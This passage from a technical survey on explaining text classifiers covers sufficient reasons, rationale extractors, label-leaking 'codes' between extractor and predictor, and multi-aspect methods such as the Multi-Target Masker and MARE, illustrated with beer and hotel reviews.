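The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Suppose a classifier requires at least one compliment on each aspect, and a review contains two compliments on each. With five aspects there are 2⁵ = 32 sufficient reasons, because each reason includes one of the two compliments on every aspect. With 20 aspects there are more than a million. The complete reason stays short because it lists each choice once: (first or second compliment on the colour) and (first or second compliment on the smell), and so on. For 20 aspects it contains 40 phrases.

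Even models that people consider easy to interpret have this problem. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a shallow tree can have exponentially many sufficient reasons for every input. By its formula, a tree with 63 yes-or-no features can classify any input after six questions and still have at least 431,439 sufficient reasons for the answer. The paper concludes that deriving one of them "is not informative enough".

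Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing every sufficient reason by computing the complete reason directly. If the classifier is available as a suitable logical circuit, this takes time proportional to the circuit's size, however many sufficient reasons there are. Obtaining the circuit is the difficult part. They cite methods for converting some types of neural network, but the resulting circuit can be very large.

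### A method that returns several sets

A cheaper approach is to look for a few separate sets. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that produces the decision when everything else is masked. Their method works with any classifier that outputs a score, and it returns a collection of such sets with no overlap:

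1. Mask the word whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until every word is masked, and record the order.
2. Restore the words, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored words form a set.
3. Remove this set from the text. If the remaining words still reach the threshold, start again with them. Otherwise stop.

On the beer review, with whole phrases in place of words, the method masks the complaint first, which raises the score to 4. It then masks the colour and the smell, and finally the taste. Restoring the taste brings the score to 2, so the first set is {T}. The remaining three phrases score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is below the threshold, and the method stops. It returns {T} alone, even though {A, R} is also sufficient. (Read literally, the printed pseudocode would discard the last set as well and return nothing, but that contradicts the guarantee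 that Carter and colleagues prove for it.)

If the reviewer had not complained about the palate, the remaining phrases would have scored 2 and the method would have returned {A, R} too. The complaint therefore keeps one of the reasons for the verdict out of the explanation. The complaint itself cannot appear there either, since Carter and colleagues prove that, for classifiers that add up weighted features, the sets their method returns exclude every feature that counts against the decision.

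They do claim that the collection is complete in one sense, which is that the classifier no longer reaches the same decision once the whole collection is masked. They infer that the values responsible for the decision must lie within the collection. The beer review shows that this inference goes too far. {T} meets their condition, but with the complaint in place the praise of taste scores only 1, so a compliment on the colour or the smell was also needed to make the review positive.

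The method can find more than one sufficient reason for a label, even when the label covers a single aspect. For one review of a barleywine, a strong ale, Carter and colleagues report three separate sets of words, each enough for a neural network to predict a positive aroma rating. But sets that do not overlap cannot represent "T and (A or R)", where both sufficient reasons contain T. Carter and colleagues rule out overlap to keep the search manageable and the number of sets small. The search is still slow, with the first round of masking alone taking 10,585 evaluations of the classifier for a 145-word beer review.

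### Highlighting the union

Another option is to highlight every phrase that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call such features relevant. For the beer review, these phrases are {A, R, T} under both the deletion test and the robust test. They score 4 on their own and the remaining text scores −1, so this selection beats every other one in the first table on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The full text does worse because it includes the complaint.

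This is a good reply to the claim that one selection cannot be enough. A single selection can indeed contain the words of every sufficient reason, as long as all those reasons consist of words in the text. But the union does not show that there were several reasons, or how they fit together. Four different rules give the same union for this review:

| Rule | Minimal sufficient sets (robust test) | Label without the praise of taste | Label without the praise of colour |
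|---|---|---|---|
| A + R + 2T − P ≥ 2 | {T, A}, {T, R} | negative | positive |
| A + R + T ≥ 1 | {A}, {R}, {T} | positive | positive |
| A + R + T ≥ 2 | {A, R}, {A, T}, {R, T} | positive | positive |
| A + R + T ≥ 3 | {A, R, T} | negative | negative |

The third rule is one of Huang and colleagues' examples, in which three features are relevant and none is necessary. Someone who sees the three compliments highlighted can't tell whether the classifier needed all of them, any two, any one, or the one about taste and one other. Marking the necessary features in a second colour would separate the first rule from the others, but not the second from the third. *ExplAIner* (2026), a language for querying classifiers, has separate queries for necessary features and minimal sufficient sets. A reader can work out the necessary features from a full list of these sets, but not the reverse.

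The union also tends to grow towards the whole text. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, describe a classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the other 999 have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. If all the features are present, every sufficient reason consists of the first feature and any 250 of the others. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ such reasons, and their union is the entire input, which doesn't distinguish the first feature from the other 999. By contrast, the first feature alone can pass the probabilistic test, because it preserves the label with a probability above 99.9999 percent when the others take random values.

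Film reviews are probably closer to this example than the beer review is, since so many of their sentences hint at the verdict. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) raises the same concern about decision trees, where so many features can be relevant that relevance may be too weak a notion to rank them. Ranking phrases by weight and sign requires a number for each one, such as a Shapley value, which is a different kind of explanation from a selection.

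Highlights are also limited to the words in the review. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, describe a patient whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. An ordinary sufficient reason is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A. But type B would have led to the same result, so the more informative reason is that she is at least 55 and has type A *or* B. Similarly, highlighting "tastes superb" does not show whether "tastes fine" would have been enough.

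### The cost of finding the reasons

With four phrases, a reader can check all 16 selections by hand, but the search is much harder for neural networks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest sufficient set under the deletion test is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The robust version belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is harder still, because a program has to search for a selection and, for each candidate, search again for values of the other features that would change the label. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a set under the deletion test that is much closer in size to the smallest one than the full text is.

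Classifiers that simply add up their evidence are an exception. The beer review exceeds its threshold by 1, so the program can leave phrases unselected as long as changing them could not lower the score by a total of more than 1. Changing the complaint cannot lower the score, since the complaint is already present. Changing the colour or the smell could lower it by 1 each, and changing the taste could lower it by 2. Starting from the smallest loss, the program leaves out the complaint and the colour, and then has to keep the smell and the taste. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding one minimal set takes little more time than sorting the features, and that a program can list the others with a limited wait between them. To find the set, the program has to work out the direction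 and weight of every phrase, but the highlight does not include this information, which the reader would have found useful.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that score each feature with a separate small neural network and add the scores. After some preparatory work on each network, its method finds a smallest robust set, and the number of checks this takes grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

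This advantage can disappear when a model also contains terms for combinations of features, such as a bonus for good colour that applies only if the taste is good. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding a smallest robust set can then be as hard as for general neural networks, even if no term involves more than a fixed number of features. They find efficient methods for models whose combinations overlap very little, and for sets that must meet a stricter test, in which the same missing feature may take different values in different terms. A set that passes this test is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. Words in a sentence often interact ("not", "hardly", "for the price"), so these results are more promising for a model that first scores a few aspects and then combines them than for one that works directly on words.

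The union can also be hard to compute. A program can tell whether a feature is necessary just by checking whether all the others are sufficient without it. Checking relevance is harder because the program has to find a minimal set that contains the feature. Huang and colleagues report that this is easy for decision trees, but they prove that it is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value can never lower the class.

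Explaining a classifier as a whole can be easier than explaining one of its decisions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives an efficient method for finding a minimal set of features that preserves the label with high average probability across a dataset. The method works for any model that itself runs efficiently. For neural networks, the paper proves that the corresponding problem for a single decision has no efficient solution unless P = NP. If the label must be preserved in every possible case, the minimal set for the whole classifier contains every feature that can ever affect the label. For the beer classifier, that means all four features, including the palate. But this explanation would be the same for every review, so it cannot show what mattered in this one.

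A network can learn to produce its own rationale. Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to output a label and a set of words together. The training penalises the network if the selected words lead to a different label, and also penalises large sets. On IMDB film reviews, the version trained with deletion selected 29 percent of the words, and deleting the rest left the label unchanged in 98.05 percent of cases. Carter and colleagues' method, applied to an ordinary network, selected 23 percent with a success rate of 97.89 percent, but it took about 15 seconds per review, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the version trained with deletion. A version trained to keep its label when the other words were randomly replaced selected half of each review. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both versions.

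This removes most of the computation needed to explain each review, but the network's set is no longer guaranteed to be minimal or even sufficient. The network also outputs only one set per review. For the copper-coloured beer, it might highlight either the taste alone or the colour and smell together, and a reader couldn't tell from the output that the other rationale existed.

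## Why do trained extractors miss or confuse aspects?

One selection can contain every phrase that counted towards a verdict, as the union of the minimal sufficient sets does for the artificial beer review. Trained extractors often select much less, or select the wrong text. Training may stop rewarding them for adding evidence once the rationale contains enough of it. It may also lead them to select words about the wrong aspect, because ratings of different aspects are correlated. The extractor may even signal the label to the predictor through meaningless words. Missing evidence and hidden signals can affect any rationale, but an extractor can confuse aspects only if the text discusses several.

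### Diminishing returns

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attributes missing evidence to the maximum mutual information criterion, the usual training goal, which favors the words most informative about the label. Its example is a food review that contains "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to identify the review as positive. Once the extractor has selected one half, adding the other hardly improves the prediction, so training does little to encourage it.

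Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be two parts of the full rationale. Together they provide

*I*(*Y*; *R*₁, *R*₂) = *I*(*Y*; *R*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *R*₂ | *R*₁)

The last term is what *R*₂ adds for a reader who already has *R*₁. Returns diminish when

*I*(*Y*; *R*₂ | *R*₁) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *R*₂)

This holds only if the two parts together provide no more information about the label than the sum of what each provides alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is not always met. It is met, for example, if the two parts are independent among reviews with the same label, which is roughly true of two remarks that both reflect the reviewer's general opinion.

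A label that combines several aspects can violate the condition. Suppose each of the four phrases in the artificial beer classifier appears in half of all reviews, independently of the others. Praise of the colour alone then provides 0.05 bits of information about the label. It provides 0.14 bits to a reader who already knows whether the review praises the taste, because the effect of the colour is easier to see once the taste is known. In general, if two aspects are independent, each provides at least as much information about the label when the other is known. Mutual information therefore does not justify skipping an aspect merely because the extractor has already found another.

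Diminishing returns also have a cause that does not depend on how the aspects are related. The predictor turns its score into a probability with an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising the score from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent, while going from 2 to 4 only raises it to 98 percent. Once the rationale has made the predictor confident, adding another aspect changes the probability only slightly, which may not be enough to offset the length penalty.

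To test for diminishing returns, Liu and colleagues took the words that annotators had marked as evidence, replaced some with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a standard predictor trained on aroma ratings. Accuracy rose with the share of marked words, but more slowly once that share passed about 60 percent. Since the label concerned aroma alone, the test shows that an extractor can miss part of the evidence on one aspect. The flat end of the S-curve makes it plausible that an extractor trained on an overall label skips whole aspects, but this test doesn't show that.

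Their remedy changes the extractor's objective but still trains the predictor to minimise the prediction loss. The predictor's encoder converts the rationale *Z* into a vector, Enc(*Z*), and the extractor minimises −log ‖Enc(*Z*)‖, an objective that favours words that make this vector long. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weight matrices typically respond to only some input directions. Words with features that the network has learned to use lie largely in those directions and produce a long vector, while irrelevant words produce a short one. In the replacement test, the vector's length grew at an increasing rate as the share of genuine words rose.

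The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of annotated words that the model selects.

| Dataset | Usual objective | Vector length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the combination works best because the prediction loss guides the extractor strongly early in training and the vector length does so later.

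On beer appearance, the extractor trained on vector length still missed much of the evidence, finding 65 percent of the annotated words. It could not have found much more than 80 percent, because it selected 14.8 percent of the text on average and the annotators had marked 18.5 percent. If the selection length is set too low before training, the extractor cannot select all the evidence.

The new objective does not use the label, so it might favour a complaint in a positive review as readily as a compliment. That would be useful, since training on prediction tends to leave such complaints out. But each of the four text datasets has labels for only one aspect, so these experiments do not test this.

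### Correlated aspects

*Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) reports an average correlation of 71.8 percent between the ratings of four aspects in the BeerAdvocate data. In 140,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, the average correlation among five aspects is 63.0 percent, and one pair reaches 86.5 percent.

If the label is an overall verdict, correlation between aspects makes an extractor miss some of them. In an extreme case, every reviewer praises either all three of a beer's taste, colour and smell or none of them. The artificial classifier's label then depends only on whether the review praises the taste. The colour and smell add no information, although the rule gives each a weight of 1, so an extractor with a length penalty would leave them out.

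When the label covers only one aspect, an extractor confuses that aspect with others that are correlated with it. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review of a sour Belgian beer with a positive smell rating. One sentence describes the smell, another the palate ("similar to the aroma, lots of funk"), and a third sums up the beer. All three predict the smell rating well, but only the sentence about the smell explains it.

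They also construct a case in which three sentences score the same on the usual criterion, mutual information with the label. The remark on smell matches the label 90 percent of the time. The summary depends on the label and also matches it 90 percent of the time. The remark on the palate matches the other two when they agree and is random otherwise, so it too matches the label 90 percent of the time. The criterion therefore gives the extractor no basis for selecting the right sentence.

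### What de-correlated data hide

Most studies avoid this problem by using de-correlated data, such as the beer subsets that Lei and colleagues selected. Antognini and colleagues report an average correlation of only 27.2 percent in these subsets. Other researchers have left out the room and value ratings of hotels because they correlated too strongly with the other ratings.

De-correlated data are a fair test of whether an extractor can locate an aspect at all, but they don't show what it would do with ordinary reviews. Antognini and colleagues found that extractors trained for one aspect at a time performed significantly worse on the original data. Chang and colleagues trained on the half of the beer reviews in which the ratings agreed most. With 20-word rationales, only 13.5 percent of the words that the 2016 model selected for appearance were about appearance, compared with 96 percent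 for the same kind of model on de-correlated data. The two set-ups differ in other ways, including the amount of training data, but 13.5 percent is worse than random selection, which gets about 18 percent right.

### Invariant rationalization

Chang and colleagues' own method relies on correlations varying between groups of reviews, which they call environments. One brewery may make good-looking beers and another beers that feel good in the mouth, so the link between palate and smell ratings will differ between brands. But the link between what a reviewer writes about the smell and the smell rating should stay the same across brands.

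In the constructed example, the share of reviews with a favourable remark on smell rises from 50 percent in the first environment to 60 percent in the second. The smell remark still matches the label 90 percent of the time. But a favourable summary now goes with a positive label 92.6 percent of the time, and an unfavourable one with a negative label 86.7 percent. The figures for the palate shift in the same way, to 91.2 and 88.3 percent. These small changes are enough to reveal which remarks are only correlated with the label.

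The method therefore maximises *I*(*Y*; *Z*) on the condition that, given the rationale *Z*, the environment tells nothing more about the label *Y*. It enforces this condition, approximately, with two predictors:

1. One predictor reads only the rationale.
2. The other reads the rationale and also receives the environment.
3. The extractor tries to keep the first predictor's loss low and to close the gap between the two losses.

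If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the rationale contains something whose link with the label varies, and the extractor pays a penalty.

Chang and colleagues first tested this on film reviews after adding commas and full stops that predicted the label in training but were misleading in the test. The 2016 model highlighted the added punctuation in 78 percent of test reviews, and the invariant model never highlighted it. On the highly correlated beer reviews, with 20-word rationales, F1 rose from 12 to 53 for appearance, from 34 to 43 for aroma and from 22 to 48 for palate.

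Prediction accuracy barely reflected the difference. With 10-word rationales for appearance, the two models predicted 75.2 and 75.7 percent of the validation labels correctly, but the precision of their rationales was 13.5 and 49.5 percent.

The method needs suitable environments, which Chang and colleagues formed in the beer experiment from the ratings of the other aspects. A dataset with only an overall label lacks such ratings, though it might record the brand. The method can also fail. In one beer review that Antognini shows, the 2016 model gives the same rationale for aroma and palate, and the invariant model gives wrong rationales for palate and taste. Antognini and Faltings report that extracting several excerpts together reduces such errors. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar punctuation test on beer reviews. Their method, which also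 aims to select causes, still selected 37.9 percent of the added marks when the label was aroma, compared with 3.0 percent for palate.

Invariant rationalization also changes the model it explains. If a classifier predicts the smell rating from remarks about the palate, highlighting those remarks is faithful. Chang and colleagues accept this, but they want rationales that explain the rating itself.

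For an overall label, the same condition could help against missing aspects. Suppose an extractor shows only the praise of taste. In the artificial classifier with independent phrases, 87.5 percent of reviews with that praise have a positive label. For a brand whose colour every reviewer praises, the figure is 100 percent. The environment, here the brand, then adds information about the label, so the condition favours including the colour. Chang and colleagues did not test this. They trained their beer models on ratings of single aspects and used the film reviews, which have an overall label, only to check whether the model ignores added punctuation.

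### Signals between the extractor and the predictor

In theory, an extractor can encode the label in the position of a single word. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this kind of failure degeneration. They trained the 2016 model on sentences about the appearance of beers and found that it tended to highlight colours. One positive review mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (foam left on the glass), but the model selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the extractor could use some colours as a code for "positive" and others for "negative".

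The model's accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for a model that read every word. The evidence for a code isn't conclusive, because drinkers may prefer some colours to others. But a model that chose short, good rationales should have included the description of the foam.

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains how training can produce such a code. At first the extractor's choices are close to random, but the predictor finds a pattern in them that fits the training labels, such as dashes happening to occur more often in the rationales of negative reviews. The extractor can then lower its loss by selecting dashes from negative reviews, which strengthens the pattern. The predictor learns too fast for the extractor to recover. In the paper's tests, rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the extractor's.

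To provoke the problem, they first trained the extractor to reveal a review's label by selecting or skipping its first word, then trained the whole model as usual on palate ratings. After the strongest version of this pretraining, the 2016 model still predicted 87.6 percent of the labels correctly, but its rationales had an F1 of 8.8, compared with 65.5 after a normal start. Their own model, FR, uses the same encoder in the extractor and the predictor, so the part that reads the rationale also learns from full texts. Its rationales had an F1 of 51.0 after the same pretraining.

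Models with a shared encoder, such as FR, can still confuse aspects. In one reported failure, FR explained a positive rating for a hotel's cleanliness by highlighting text about the breakfast and the friendly staff.

### A predictor for the unselected words

The remedy of Yu and colleagues is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the extractor did not select. The extractor's objective gets an extra term,

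max(*L*ₚ − *L*꜀ + *h*, 0)

where *L*ₚ is the predictor's loss, *L*꜀ is the complement predictor's loss and *h* is a margin. The term is zero only if the unselected words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least *h*. If the extractor signals the label with a dash, the real evidence stays outside the rationale, where the complement predictor can find it.

This raised the 2016 model's recall from 80.0 to 85.2 percent on full reviews with appearance ratings and 20 percent of the words selected. The effect was small on the sentences about appearance alone, where rationales averaged eight words. A network that read only the unselected words could still predict 73.2 percent of the labels, down from 74.6 percent. Guessing would get about half right, so a good deal of usable evidence was still outside the rationale.

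The complement predictor helps with an overall label because any aspect left out of the rationale may reveal that label, which pushes the extractor to include every aspect. It can make confusion worse when the label rates a single aspect. Chang and colleagues point out that the complement predictor can also exploit misleading clues, so the extractor has to select those too. They left the method out of their punctuation test because it was bound to fail. On the highly correlated beer reviews, its F1 for appearance was 14.5, barely above the 2016 model's 12.3.

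### An attacker that looks for codes

Liu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that de-correlated data do not prevent codes, because selection itself can create a false correlation. For example, full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the extractor selects them only from positive reviews, a full stop in a rationale becomes a perfect sign of a positive label.

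In an experiment on beer aroma, Liu and colleagues had an extractor select a random 10 percent of each text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training data, but a predictor trained on full texts got about 58 percent right when given the same fragments. The researchers conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

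The 58 percent may underestimate the evidence in the fragments, because the full-text predictor had never been trained on anything like them. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on a random 10 percent of the words reached 65.7 percent on appearance, still far below 95 percent. However, the first predictor also did much worse on new reviews, so part of its success was ordinary overfitting. The experiment shows how easily a predictor can learn from meaningless selections, which a code requires, but random selection is not itself a code.

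Their fix adds an attacker, a second extractor that searches each text for words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to assign both labels equal probability when given the attacker's selections. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker should have difficulty finding any in a negative review.

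Mixed reviews complicate this, because a negative review may well contain real praise. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate what happens if the attacker selects it. Let *P*₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a particular kind of praise, and *P*₂ the share of negative reviews that do. The predictor's confidence that this praise means "positive" settles at

1 − *P*₂ / (2*P*₁ + 2*P*₂)

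If the praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this figure is never below 75 percent, so the predictor still gets the direction right.

The same formula gives a confidence of 75 percent for a full stop that is equally common in positive and negative reviews. In this idealised case, the attacker makes a code less rewarding than real evidence, but not worthless. The attacker could also disadvantage weaker aspects. Suppose praise of the taste is almost unknown in negative reviews, while praise of the colour is nearly as common there as in positive ones. The predictor would be almost certain about the taste but only about 75 percent confident about the colour, so an extractor that can highlight only a little text would have even less reason to show the colour.

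In practice, with about 10 percent of the words selected, the attacker raised the 2016 model's F1 from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. After the repair, attacks succeeded only about half the time, as they would by chance. These results come from a single random seed and from de-correlated beer reviews with a label for each aspect, so they provide little evidence about overall verdicts.

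### Doubts about the repairs

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, doubt that such repairs can make rationales trustworthy while the extractor remains a black box. They imagine an extractor that chooses the label itself and encodes it by selecting the first word for "positive" or the first two for "negative". Adding a complement predictor would not prevent this, because the extractor could also select all the real evidence and the main predictor could still use only the code. The longer rationale would make the code harder to notice.

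The attacker might detect this code, since it could copy the pattern for "positive" in a negative review. Zheng and colleagues also describe a subtler extractor, which chooses the label first and then selects the three words that best fit it, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined model that highlights only "nice". Such words do carry sentiment, so a predictor should respond to them, and there is no meaningless pattern to remove.

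These are constructed cases. Zheng and colleagues tested real extractors by replacing single words in film review sentences with words of similar meaning and keeping the cases where the predicted label did not change. The rationale changed in 23 percent of cases for the 2016 model and 34 percent for HardKuma. For HardKuma, more than 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing.

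This instability can arise without a code, because a sentence can contain several sufficient rationales and a small change may switch an extractor from one to another. But it makes a highlight unreliable as a list of the aspects that counted, since replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the list without changing the verdict.

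## Does it help to train one rationale for each labelled aspect?

BeerAdvocate and TripAdvisor ask reviewers to rate each aspect separately. Researchers can use those ratings to train one extractor per aspect, as Lei and colleagues did, but an extractor trained on one aspect alone may select text about a correlated aspect. A model that learns all the aspects together can assign each phrase to the aspect whose rating the phrase predicts best.

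### The Multi-Target Masker

Antognini and colleagues built such a model, the Multi-Target Masker. For each word, it computes a probability for every aspect and one more for "irrelevant", and these probabilities add up to 1. The model then:

1. makes a copy of the text for each aspect and multiplies every word's vector by its probability for that aspect;
2. passes all the copies through the same encoder;
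3. gives each encoded copy to a separate classifier, which predicts the rating of that aspect.

The rationale for an aspect consists of the words for which that aspect is the most probable option.

Training minimises the prediction losses for all the aspects plus two penalties. For a text of *L* words and *T* aspects, let *M*ₜ be the list of probabilities for word *t*. The penalties depend on

- selected share = (1/*L*) Σ (1 − probability that word *t* is irrelevant)
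- switching = (1/*L*) Σ ‖*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁‖₁ / (*T* + 1)

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two neighbouring words' probabilities. The first penalty pulls the selected share towards a preset value, 15 percent for beer reviews and 10 percent for hotel reviews, which all the aspects have to divide among them. The other pulls switching towards zero, so that neighbouring words tend to belong to the same aspect. In one beer review, the highlights of an attention model without these penalties changed aspect 56 times, compared with 3 times for the Multi-Target Masker.

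Probabilities can also represent ambiguity. In the sentence "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", the word "room" is relevant to the ratings for room, cleanliness and location, so the model can assign it a probability of one third for each. But a plain highlight shows only the most probable aspect, so the reader can't see the ambiguity. Fractional probabilities also weaken the guarantee that a classifier didn't use words outside its own highlight, because a word highlighted for smell may still reach the taste classifier in scaled-down form.

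The model handled correlated ratings well. After one training run on ordinary beer reviews, its precision was 96.7 percent for appearance, 96.6 for smell and 81.7 for palate, slightly better than the 2016 model achieved with a separate de-correlated dataset for each aspect. A likely reason is that the aspects compete for words. If a remark about smell goes mostly to the smell classifier, little of it is left to help predict the palate rating.

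Antognini and colleagues also compared how well the models predict the ratings. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the aspects.

| Model | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Full-text classifier without explanations | 76.45 | 90.30 |
| 2016 model, trained once per aspect | 76.62 | 87.52 |
| Multi-Target Masker | 78.55 | 89.94 |
| Full-text classifier with the masks as extra input | 78.94 | 90.79 |

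They conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. For the Multi-Target Masker, this holds on beer reviews but not quite on hotel reviews. The most accurate model on both datasets receives every word at full strength, with the mask values attached, so its highlights don't limit which words it can use.

### MARE

*MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) lets a word belong fully to several aspects at once. The model places one special token per aspect in front of the review and feeds everything into BERT. It compares each special token with each word to produce a mask of zeros and ones for that aspect. Two words can then exchange information only if at least one mask includes both. If a review says "good place" and "bad service", the location token receives information from the first phrase and the service token from the second.

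MARE keeps the aspects apart with what Jiang and colleagues call hard deletion, which blocks attention between deleted and remaining words in both directions and sets the deleted positions to zero. An earlier technique stopped the remaining words from drawing on deleted ones, but the deleted positions could still take in information from the remaining words, and words selected for different aspects could mix. MARE's F1 for palate was 82.0 out of 100 with hard deletion and 3.9 with the earlier technique.

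The separation is still incomplete when aspects share a word. If the rationales for cleanliness and location both include "room", that word can draw on the evidence for both aspects and, in the next layer, pass information from one rationale to the other.

MARE also deletes nothing until the ninth layer of the network. By then, each word's vector may contain information from the whole review, so a highlight of "tastes superb" would not show that the model ignored a complaint about the palate. Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023) had already accepted this limitation in *You Only Forward Once*, which introduced YOFO, a predecessor of MARE that handles one aspect at a time. They argue that a rationale should support a prediction but need not produce it, and state that YOFO predicts from the full text.

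Both models match human annotations much better than the 2016 model does. The table shows F1 scores for the selected words, averaged over three aspects.

| Data | 2016 model | YOFO | MARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-correlated beer reviews, longer rationales | 65.6 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| De-correlated beer reviews, shorter rationales | 53.7 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Correlated beer reviews, 10 percent of words | 28.4 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
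| Hotel reviews | 37.4 | 56.0 | 56.7 |

MARE's headline result, 88.8 against 65.6 for the 2016 model, comes from de-correlated reviews, which are easier than natural ones. On correlated reviews MARE scores lower, but its lead is even larger. However, YOFO, which does not learn the aspects together, achieves most of the improvement in every row, so much of the gain probably comes from BERT and from letting the early layers process the full text. MARE scores 0.7 to 4.0 points higher than YOFO, though on hotel reviews it is slightly worse for service and cleanliness.

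Better highlights did not lead to much better predictions. On de-correlated beer reviews with longer rationales, MARE's palate rationales had an F1 score of 82.0, compared with 65.5 for the 2016 model, but MARE predicted 88.0 percent of the palate labels correctly and the 2016 model 90.0 percent.

### Evidence for and against one label

Text can also be divided by the label it supports. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) objected, two years before Antognini and Faltings, that a single overall selection lumps together a product's pros and cons. Their model instead produces one rationale for "positive" and another for "negative" from the same review.

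To learn what counts as evidence for "positive", the model trains three networks against each other:

1. One extractor selects words from positive reviews.
2. Another selects words from negative reviews and tries to make them look like the first extractor's selections.
3. A discriminator tries to tell which extractor a selection came from.

The first extractor cooperates with the discriminator, so it does best by selecting words that the second extractor can rarely find. Suppose "superb" occurs in 40 percent of positive reviews and 5 percent of negative ones, and both extractors select it whenever it occurs. If the two kinds of review are equally common, a selected "superb" has an 89 percent chance of coming from a positive review (0.40/0.45). A full stop gives the first extractor no such advantage, because the second can select one just as often. Chang and colleagues prove that this game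 favours words typical of the class, but only under simplifying assumptions, including that words occur independently within each class.

For the copper-coloured beer, an ideal version would list the three compliments as evidence for "positive" and "thin and watery in the mouth" as evidence for "negative". This would restore the complaint that ordinary extractors tend to leave out, but it would not name the aspects or show how much weight the complaint carried. The method also looks for evidence for whichever label it is given, so finding a complaint does not show that any classifier used it.

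On Amazon reviews with separate comments on pros and cons, 72 percent of the words selected as evidence against the true label were correct for books and 76 percent for electronics. Recall was only 20 and 14 percent, so most of the opposing evidence was not selected.

Chang and colleagues also trained their model separately for each aspect of beers and hotels. For a beer review with a positive appearance rating, the model selected a description of the foam as supporting evidence and "really light body like water" as opposing evidence, but the opposing phrase describes the palate. People shown the opposing evidence for hotel cleanliness guessed the sentiment it was selected to support 69 percent of the time, but the text was often about other aspects.

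Dividing text by label can also conflict with dividing it by aspect. On beer aroma, the class-wise model's F1 was 40.1, compared with 57.3 for the 2016 model. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotated aroma passages often mix praise and criticism, so a model that correctly selects only the praise misses part of the passage. Fully explaining a mixed review requires dividing the text both ways.

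### The step from aspects to a verdict

Even perfect rationales for every aspect would not explain the overall verdict. Suppose a model labels the copper-coloured beer positive for appearance, aroma and taste and negative for palate, and highlights the right phrase for each. The artificial classifier labels the review positive, while a stricter classifier that requires every aspect to be positive labels it negative. The aspect labels and highlights are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why the verdicts differ.

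Jiang and colleagues illustrate MARE with a review of a New York hotel. MARE labels the hotel's location, service and cleanliness positive and finds text for each. The guest also mentions a room without natural light and noisy air conditioning, but explains that "the situation is much more important". This remark compares the location with the noise, and separate aspect labels cannot record that comparison.

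Treating the overall rating as one more aspect does not solve the problem. Antognini and colleagues tried this by having the Multi-Target Masker produce a fifth mask for a beer's overall rating. But each word's probabilities must add up to 1. If "superb" has a probability of 0.9 for taste, at most 0.1 is left for the overall rating. The better the model assigns evidence to individual aspects, the less of that evidence can appear in the rationale for the overall rating.

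### Essay scores with a reason for each trait

Recent work on automated essay scoring has the same gap. Essay scoring systems rate several traits, such as content, organization and style, and some explain each score in a sentence instead of highlighting words. Researchers measure agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

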